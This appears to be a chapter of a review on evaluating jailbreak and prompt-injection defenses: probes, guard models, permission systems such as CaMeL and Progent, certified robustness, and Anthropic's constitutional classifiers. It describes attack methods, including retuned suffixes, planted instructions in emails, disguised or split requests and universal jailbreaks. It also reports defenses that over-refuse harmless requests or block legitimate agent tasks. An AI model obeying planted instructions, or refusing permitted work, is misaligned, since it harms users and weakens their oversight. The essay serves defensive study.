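People often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, which makes failures hard to interpret. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided this disagreement by defining an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions meant to elicit the word, such as which basketball team wears purple, and used most of them to train three small open models in two stages.

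In the first stage, each model learned to prefer answers without the word. In the second stage, adversarial training, the researchers optimized suffixes on the first-stage model, added them to half of the training questions, and trained the model further. The table shows how often Vicuna avoided the word on test questions.

| Version of Vicuna | English questions | French questions | Original suffixes | Retuned suffixes |
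|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 10.9% | 23.9% | – | – |
| First stage | 100% | 99.6% | 3.5% | – |
| Both stages | 99.3% | 24.6% | 100% | 0% |

The original suffixes in the test came from the same search on the first-stage model as the training suffixes, but were not themselves used in training. Adversarial training therefore carried over to new suffixes of the same origin, but gave no protection once the attacker retuned. Retuning did take more work after training. For one of the other models, the attacker used a 20-token suffix and 100 search steps with no defense, compared with 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after both stages.

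The French questions needed no search, and they also revealed a problem. After adversarial training, Vicuna avoided the word in French about as rarely as it had with no defense. Weak French can't explain this, because the first-stage model had done almost perfectly on the same questions. The other two models fell less, from 98.2% to 68.1% and from 98.6% to 73.3%. Kim and colleagues picked the first-stage models partly for their French scores but picked the adversarially trained ones without regard to French, which may have widened the gap.

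The French test doesn't quite follow the study's own rule, because it forbids the word "violet", which the definition allows. A model that had learned only to avoid the letters p-u-r-p-l-e would obey the rule and fail the test. The result is still informative, since the first stage had evidently taught Vicuna to avoid the color word in both languages, and adversarial training left it with a much narrower behavior.

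All three undefended models avoided the word more often in French than in English. Llama 2, for example, avoided it 36.5% of the time in French and 15.1% in English. This may be because their French answers were worse. A model that can't answer well in a language can look safer in it, so an evaluator who translates a test should also measure how well the model does ordinary tasks in that language.

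### Position and trigger words in injection defenses

An evaluator can find shortcuts in prompt-injection defenses using only harmless text. As the section on control experiments described, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused most harmless exam questions that came second in a prompt. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral trained with SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign. It refused 1.1% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 89.6% when they came second, while the undefended model refused under 3% in either position. When they put five questions in one prompt, a StruQ-trained Mistral was less likely to answer each question than the one before it.

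They also tested five filters on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested again.

| Filter | Blocked with the words | Blocked without them |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words caused more than half of the false alarms from Protect AI's filter and most of those from PromptGuard 2. They made almost no difference to Deepset's filter, but only because it blocked nearly everything with or without them. An evaluator who looked only at the change in false alarms would rank Deepset's filter first.

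The evidence for a third shortcut, unfamiliar topics, is weaker. The defended models scored lower on science and general-knowledge exams, but Li and colleagues didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. All of these tests used harmless text, so they measure only false alarms. They don't show whether a filter that overreacts to certain words also misses attacks that lack them.

### Probes that learn phrasing

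A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, here to detect harmful requests. Probes are popular because they add very little computation. JBShield uses a similar idea.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, and correctly classified at least 98% of new examples from the same sets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. Probes on larger models did no better. One on Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on familiar data but caught only about 0.5% of unfamiliar harmful requests.

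These probes caught less of the harmful text than random guessing, which would have caught half. They labeled most unfamiliar text harmless, including 79% to 95% of a harmless set. Part of the failure may therefore come from a misplaced cutoff, which a developer could move, but these accuracy figures don't show how much of the failure would remain.

Wang and colleagues then looked for what the probes had learned:

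- A program that only counted words and short phrases also did well on the familiar data, with 84% to 100% accuracy.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests.
- They had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions. On Llama 3.1 8B, false alarms for one set fell from 79% to 4%.
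- On the harmless half of XSTest, where the wording is alarming, the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

The word-counting result shows only that a shortcut was available. The rephrasing result is much stronger evidence, because the requests were harmless both times and only the phrasing changed. The training data is probably the cause. If all the harmful examples come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can succeed by telling the datasets apart. Zheng and colleagues' matched questions, which differed in harm but shared a verb and a format, suggest that activations do carry some information about harm, but the probes' training did not require them to use it.

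### Leaving out a whole dataset

One remedy is to train a classifier on many datasets and test it on another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, of which 11 each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. In an ordinary test, where every dataset appears in both training and testing, a classifier could label every prompt in those 11 correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from.

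In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) report that leaving out whole datasets lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 8 to 16 points out of 100. They also report that the dataset-specific features identified in the study did not cause the drop. A classifier can evidently depend on its training sources in ways that are hard to identify.

David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tried to make probes generalize better to new datasets. They added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify that message, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.8 points across nine held-out datasets with malicious prompts.

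In David and Fomin's controls, an instruction to label the message "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to the letters, raised the average by 3.6 points, while an unrelated fact about the ocean changed it by only 0.1. So the gain came from asking for a classification. Naming the malicious class added almost nothing to that gain, although it did help when the probe had to keep false alarms very rare. Better results on unfamiliar data therefore don't prove that a probe detects harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that theirs does. Averages can also mislead, since an instruction to read the message carefully seemed to have little effect overall but cut the AUROC on one dataset from 83 to 63.

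Input length also matters in practice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probe designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. New designs solved this problem, but good results across other changes, such as multi-turn conversations, also required varied training data.

### Guard models on new prompts

Guard models are larger than probes and often train on far more data, but some also do much worse on unpublished prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, about 6.5 percentage points.

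The two sets differ in more than novelty. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, while the public set had hundreds of harmless prompts, so a guard that let almost everything through would be less accurate on the new set for that reason alone. Qwen3Guard still did poorly on the harmful prompts. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. A more serious problem is that the new prompts may have been harder than the public ones even for a guard that had trained on neither, since more than half presented a harmful request as research or corporate work. A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a guard is good either, because a guard that is equally poor on both sets has no drop.

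A fair test of a detector on unfamiliar inputs must also include the threat it was built to detect, in a new form. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that Protect AI's injection detector had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts new to the detector. Those prompts came from a collection of plain harmful and harmless requests. The detector is designed to find planted instructions, so it would not be expected to flag a harmful request that contains none. The zero score may therefore reflect this mismatch rather than the memorization that *GuardNet* infers.

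Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes guard models less sensitive to their training data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained two guards from the same base model, each on reasoning about a different collection of prompts. One collection had many more jailbreaks and role-playing scenarios, but the guards did about equally well on safety benchmarks. However, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for both collections, and what the guards learned from it may explain their similar results.

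### Two misleading zeros in safety routing

A safety router sends each request to whichever of several models seems least likely to give a harmful reply. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied how evaluations of routers change when the test requests come from unfamiliar categories. Their main data were 44 models' replies to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted a reply as harmful if either of two AI judges did.

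The requests were first split at random, so every category could appear in both training and testing. A classifier that read only the request reached an AUROC of 0.86 in predicting which models would reply harmfully. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 when whole categories were left out of training, so much of its apparent skill had come from recognizing the category.

Researchers normally compare a router with the best single model, and at least one major benchmark picks that model using the test results. The table shows how that choice affects the comparison when the categories are unfamiliar.

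| Method, with all 44 models available | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on the test requests | 0% |
| Router | 8.2% |
| Best single model, chosen on the training requests | 11.3% |

The 0% comes from picking the safest model separately for each of the five parts of Bhatti and Vaddina's test, which covered different categories. With 44 candidates and fewer requests in each part, there was always a model that gave no harmful replies. Over all 393 requests, even the safest model gave 13 harmful replies (3.3%). No router could have beaten the 0% baseline, even with perfect predictions. Compared with a model that a developer could have chosen in advance, the router is 3 points better instead of 8 points worse.

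Those 3 points aren't evidence for routing either. When tuned for unfamiliar categories with all 44 models available, the router sent every request in a given part to the same model, so it was just another way of choosing a single model.

The size of the hindsight advantage is uncertain. It was 11.3 points with both judges and 1.2 with only one. In a comparison using pairs of models, leaving out categories raised the advantage by 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 after the researchers removed the copyright requests. Three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test the researchers had set beforehand.

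Their other result of zero successful attacks comes from tests of four restrictions on AI agents, such as requiring the user's confirmation or blocking network access. No attack succeeded in 130 episodes with each restriction. But after matching the episodes with comparable undefended runs, Bhatti and Vaddina found that only 10 could show whether a restriction helped. With no successes in 10 episodes, the true success rate could be as high as 30.8%, whereas it would probably be below 2.8% if all 130 were informative. The logs also contain no sign that any software enforced the restrictions, so the agents may have recognized the attacks and refused on their own.

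### Does adversarial training carry over to other attacks?

Larger models might generalize more broadly from the same training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this with classifiers built from language models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as spotting spam. They trained the classifiers on GCG suffixes, optimizing new ones against the current model in every round, and then tested them with different attacks. Those attacks still involved a search, so this test is harder than the others in this section, but it varies the same features.

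At every model size, the protection also worked against a weaker suffix algorithm. When the attack string was placed 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly with further training or stopped improving. When the string was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although the researchers ran that test only once. The larger models had learned a defense that depended less on the string's position, but it still worked partly by guarding against attacks at the end of the text.

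Larger model size didn't always help. Training on strings of random tokens made small models somewhat harder to attack with GCG, lowering attack success rates from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained less from the same training.

Hardening a model against one threat may weaken it against another. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) found that manipulation by another AI agent succeeded 39.2% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model and 11.5% of the time against its base model. However, they ran Meta SecAlign without the separate data field that the defense relies on.

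### Passing the test and then meeting an attacker

An evaluator's changes cover a few of the ways an input could be unfamiliar, whereas an attacker looks for the one that works. Even choosing among a few options can help the attacker. In another of Bhatti and Vaddina's experiments, an attacker picked from a handful of published templates for planting instructions, without optimizing them or writing any new text. The attacker used half of the recorded runs to find the template that GPT-5.4 flagged least often. On the other half, the share of runs in which the model flagged the planted instructions fell from 22.6% to 3.0%.

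Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested attacks that make a guard model judge something other than the harmful request. They succeeded 75% of the time. After Kanwat retrained the guard, kinds of attack left out of the training succeeded only 0.8% to 1.6% of the time, but a search guided by the guard's score fooled the retrained guard on 47 of 50 requests. Without the search, the low success rate would have looked like strong evidence that the guard had learned to resist such attacks in general.

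The left-out attacks all shared a structural feature with the training attacks, and the search usually succeeded by changing that feature. For 26 of those 47 requests, the search also found ordinary harmless text that got the request past the guard without any of the original trick.

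## Proofs, permission rules and checks outside the model

Experiments give only a lower bound on the attack success rate, but a proof can give an upper bound. That bound holds for every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so it doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill. Few AI defenses come with a proof, and the existing proofs cover much less than a developer would want.

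### A guarantee for small changes to images

The best-known example is randomized smoothing, the image defense that inspired SmoothLLM. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that researchers now use. The procedure is:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
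2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label, A.
4. Estimate pA, the probability that a noisy copy gets label A, and pB, the probability of the runner-up.
5. Calculate the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, like z in the section on control experiments. No image change smaller than R can alter the majority label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values, which range from 0 to 1.

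Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. The two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. A change of size 1 can turn one color value from black to white, or shift 1,000 of them by 8 out of 255.

The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so noisy copies of the attacked image look much like noisy copies of the original. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the probability of label A can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), where Φ converts positions back into probabilities. In the example, the probability is at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1. The attacker must move the image by at least 1.16 before the probability can fall to 50%, where A might lose its majority.

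Randomized smoothing shifts the classifier's inputs so far that, as Cohen and colleagues note, the noisy images barely overlap with natural ones. They had to train the classifier on noisy images to make the method work. Even so, the protection inside the certified radius R can't be a distribution-shift artifact. The proof covers every image within R, including any that an attacker with the weights and unlimited time would choose, so retuning the attack can't help.

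In practice pA has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for pA, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per photograph. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
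| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. An attacker who changes every color value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 8 out of 255, the usual budget in the section on image classifiers, moves it a distance of about 12.

### A guarantee for added text

A limit on how much an attacker can change the input makes little sense for a chatbot. An attacker has no reason to keep the change small, and can add a suffix longer than the request or rewrite the request completely. SmoothLLM's guarantee avoids this problem, but it relies on the assumption that the attacker's suffix is fragile.

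*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) instead limited the number of added tokens. Its defense, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the prompt.

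Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and d is 20. The filter checks 21 versions of the prompt, the shortest of which is the original request without the suffix. The attacker can't use the suffix to influence the result for that version. If the filter flags the plain request as harmful, the defense will also block the request when any suffix of up to 20 tokens is added. Researchers can therefore calculate the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter flags plain harmful requests.

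With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed rate was 92%, and 97% of harmless prompts got through. A small classifier trained for the task raised these rates to 100% and 98%. However, its harmful training examples came from the same collection as the test requests, and such scores can fall sharply on other data, as the section on unfamiliar inputs described.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a 40-token request with 20 added tokens, the defense needs 21 checks if the added tokens form a suffix, up to about 1,200 if they can form a block anywhere in the prompt, and more than four quadrillion if the attacker can scatter them. More checks also make a false alarm more likely. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, would block 19% of harmless prompts after 21 checks. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by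 also training the small classifier on shortened harmless prompts.

They also built faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still catches over 90% of GCG attacks.

Erase-and-check guarantees that added tokens can't hide a request the filter would otherwise flag, but there is no proof that the filter flags harmful requests correctly. The guarantee also doesn't cover requests that the attacker has reworded. If a harmful request is presented as part of a story, erasing tokens won't recover the plain version, so the defense depends on whether the filter flags the story. PAIR and other fluent attacks use this kind of rewording.

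### Fixing the actions before reading the text

Prompt injection is easier to control in one respect, because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the agent from different sources. A system can therefore decide what to allow before any model reads the attacker's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this to the solution to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form became a database command. Programmers began fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the text could no longer act as a command. Better detection of malicious text didn't solve the problem.

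CaMeL, a 2025 system, applies this idea to agents. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts work together. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it can't use tools and only extracts values for the program, such as a date or a name. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

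Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of Thursday's meeting in an email and send it to Bob. The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the time and sends it to Bob. An instruction planted in the email can make the quarantined model extract the wrong time, but it can't add a step to the program. If Bob's address also came from the email, an attacker could try to replace it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient as an example of why CaMeL's labels are useful, since a rule can block private data from being sent to an address from an untrusted source.

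A program written in advance is less useful when the user says "do what Alice's email asks", because nobody knows the steps until the agent has read the email. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by letting the permissions change. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, such as "allow Slack messages, but only to this account". Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

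An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise an expansion. Narrowings take effect at once, while expansions need approval. Here is the task that Shi and colleagues use as their example:

1. The user asks the agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
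2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the account and sending Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the account, and the policy model restricts Slack messages to that recipient. This is a narrowing and takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the policy model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, the solver marks the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.
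5. If the agent tries to send the email anyway, the code finds no rule that allows it and blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to Slack.

Progent guarantees that the set of allowed actions can't grow without approval, whatever the attacker writes. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many user tasks as before.

However, that 1.0% does not test the guarantee. In the main experiments, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so nothing stopped the policy from growing. The result mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies, even when the text it read contained planted instructions. The first policy alone, which GPT-4o wrote before seeing any untrusted text, cut attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6%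 of updates were expansions, so this review need not take much time.

### Ten defenses against a retuned attack

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke did not include systems like these. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses, four of which restrict what the agent can do. DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance and uses a language model to check for departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive input, such as a payee, comes from untrusted text.

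In the retuned attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the planted text over six rounds. Its only feedback is how many times each version succeeded across the user tasks in which the agent reads it, and it gets no information about which defense is running. The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4o mini, with 57 user tasks and 389 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo.

| Defense | User tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Retuned attack succeeds |
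|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder to ignore planted instructions | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (a model that deletes planted instructions) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
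| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The retuned attack did worse than the fixed one in some rows, because Ma and colleagues required its text to be new. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better.

Retuning raised the attack's success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28%, but barely affected the systems that restrict the agent's actions. CaMeL's perfect score is limited evidence that such restrictions work, because an agent that fails at three quarters of its user's tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's too. Progent and ROPE are better evidence, because the agent completed nearly as many tasks with them as without a defense, and neither attack succeeded more than 8.2% of the time.

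A better attack would probably do more damage. Nasr and colleagues' longer search got past PIGuard 71% of the time on a different model, compared with 28% here. To save money, Ma and colleagues also retuned the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with one model supplying the policies or plans, then measured success with another, so those two results come partly from transferred attacks. Four of the six *AutoDojo* researchers also designed ROPE.

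### A small independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent's weakest part, the language model that updates the policy. Their planted text presented the attacker's action as a harmless step that the user had already approved. They tested an agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, and ran everything three times.

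| Suite | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% is a reason to doubt the adapted attack, since an attacker would do better with the old one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording, meant to fool the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run the new text against the undefended agent, which would have tested this. The workspace suite is also uninformative, because the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without a defense.

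In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers are independent of Progent's designers, but they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They describe the result as one preliminary data point, which seems right.

### A filter that shared its scorer's blind spots

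*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) seems to give the clearest case for checks in ordinary code. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt and tested nine configurations, one with no defense. An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and refined the ones that came closest to extracting the secrets.

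Used alone, every defense that instructed the model or screened the user's input eventually failed. The attacker got past the input screen in round 39 and a written ban on revealing secrets in round 49. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277. The two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000.

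The filter and the program that scored the attacks both looked for exact pieces of the system prompt, so the filter was built to block any reply that the scorer would have counted as a leak. Both programs could have missed a reply that reworded an instruction or spelled out a secret with a space after each letter, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The test confirms that the filter's code worked, but finding zero leaks is almost no evidence about leaks in other forms. Rando and colleagues had warned about this kind of overlap between a filter and a judge.

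The control without the filter is also inconclusive. When the researchers combined all the defenses except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret was worth 0.30, so even without the filter the scorer found no secrets in the replies, only the chatbot's name or a few phrases from its instructions.

Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt and letting separate software use them when needed. This offers a much stronger guarantee, because a model can't reveal a password it has never received. Their company, Swept AI, sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends, but keeping secrets out of the prompt doesn't require it.

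### What it costs to restrict an agent

How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model that writes the program. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL reduced the share of user tasks completed from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o mini and from 77% to 53% with the newer GPT-5.4 mini. Narisetty and colleagues report that in CaMeL's own evaluation with OpenAI's o3, the agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defense. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the reduction will shrink further as models get better at planning and writing code.

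Badly chosen permissions are harder to fix. Ma and colleagues repeated their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and everyday life. Progent's policies blocked so much legitimate work that an agent based on GPT-4o mini completed only 6.7% of user tasks, down from 46.7%, and the fixed attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks, and attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed detailed handwritten rules for each set of tasks.

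The code in these systems enforces a policy exactly, but it can't verify that the policy or the labels it relies on are correct. If a user pastes text from a malicious web page into a request, the text gets the user's authority, and every later check will treat it as trusted.

Some harms involve no forbidden action. An attacker might only want the agent to give the user a misleading summary or recommend one hotel over another. Progent and CaMeL do not try to prevent these harms. Information can also leak without an explicit message. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such side channels against CaMeL itself, one of which uses the errors a program produces when it fails.

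### Attacks that use permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to be able to send money and take the amount and account number from the bill. If an attacker has altered the bill, the malicious payment uses the same tool as a legitimate one. A rule that allows any payment lets the attack through, while a rule that rejects account numbers from untrusted documents also blocks payment of a genuine bill.

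Such tasks are common, because people delegate work to avoid specifying every detail. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. Their retuned attack got past PIGuard in 17% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in 54% when the user had left the choice of action to a document. Against the systems that restrict actions, the rate was at most 11% in every group. But for many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so they also stopped the agent from doing what the user wanted. The most open group contained only four tasks, too few for firm conclusions.

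In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 320 attacks for this situation, where the user's request is incomplete and the planted text fits the task. Their defense records which text led to each proposed action and sets aside passages that look out of place. It then checks whether the remaining text supports the action and whether the action fits the user's original request. The defense cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack. They report that it also resisted an attacker who knew how it worked.

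ARGUS can handle the electricity bill because its checks depend on what the text means, but this also makes it a weaker guarantee. Whether a passage looks out of place or supports a payment is a matter of interpretation, so a well-written false bill might pass every check. The user may need to confirm the account number, although people who have to approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests.

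### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL, Progent and *AutoDojo* all assume that the user is honest. This is reasonable for prompt injection, where the system has to establish whether the user authorized an action. It can often do this by tracing where an instruction came from, without interpreting the instruction. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so CaMeL's privileged model would treat the jailbreak as a trusted request and write a program to carry it out.

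Rules can still limit what a malicious user achieves through an agent's actions. Progent lets an organization set permanent rules that no user's request can override. A bank could use such a rule to cap transfers, and jailbreaking the model would not raise the cap. The rule works because the bank can define the forbidden action precisely.

Precise definitions also work for text, when they exist. In Kim and colleagues' purple problem, a few lines of code that searched each answer for the forbidden word would have stopped every possible attack, which adversarial training failed to do. But no list of words can define a dangerous chemistry answer, because facts that are harmless in a textbook may be harmful in a set of instructions.

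A system that has to judge harm therefore needs a person or a model to do it. A guard model that runs outside the main model is still a neural network, not a fixed rule, and an attacker can search for its mistakes. I think the results for CaMeL, Progent and ROPE are good evidence that permission rules can make agents harder to hijack, but almost no evidence about whether a chatbot will refuse a cleverly worded harmful request.

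## Evidence from deployed systems

When a company releases a defended model, people attack it without being asked and change their methods when the old ones fail. Prize programs and government testers add experts who may spend days or weeks on one system. Few laboratory studies involve that much human effort, but researchers control who attacks and how hard, which nobody does in the field. Someone who breaks a safeguard to misuse a model also has no reason to report it.

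### How constitutional classifiers screen a conversation

The main case here is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which is separate from the constitution that sets out Claude's values. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version:

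1. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each item on the list. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. The developers translate and paraphrase these texts and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. Two language models learn to classify the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.
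4. In use, one classifier reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

The training data contains permitted and forbidden texts on the same subjects, and the developers disguise both kinds. This should make it harder for the classifiers to rely on topic or style alone, the way many of the probes and filters in the previous sections did.

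### A bounty program and a public demo

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) on ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

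However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it's hard to know how much of its resistance came from detecting harm and how much from refusing so many requests in general.

The number of failed attempts is also misleading, because most of them would have failed without any defense. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% got a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the questions to get past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

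The team then built a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these attacks were meant to evade classifiers, but all were fixed in advance.

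In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo in which people tried to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had succeeded on all eight questions.

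Participants had probably learned from their failures, but Anthropic also gave them a new incentive on the third day by announcing prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. An automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge.

The demo is usually reported as producing one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. That figure includes only the time spent by the 339 people who got past at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours, so the apparent time needed for a breach depends on which users we include.

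### Four versions of the classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier could not interpret it without the question.

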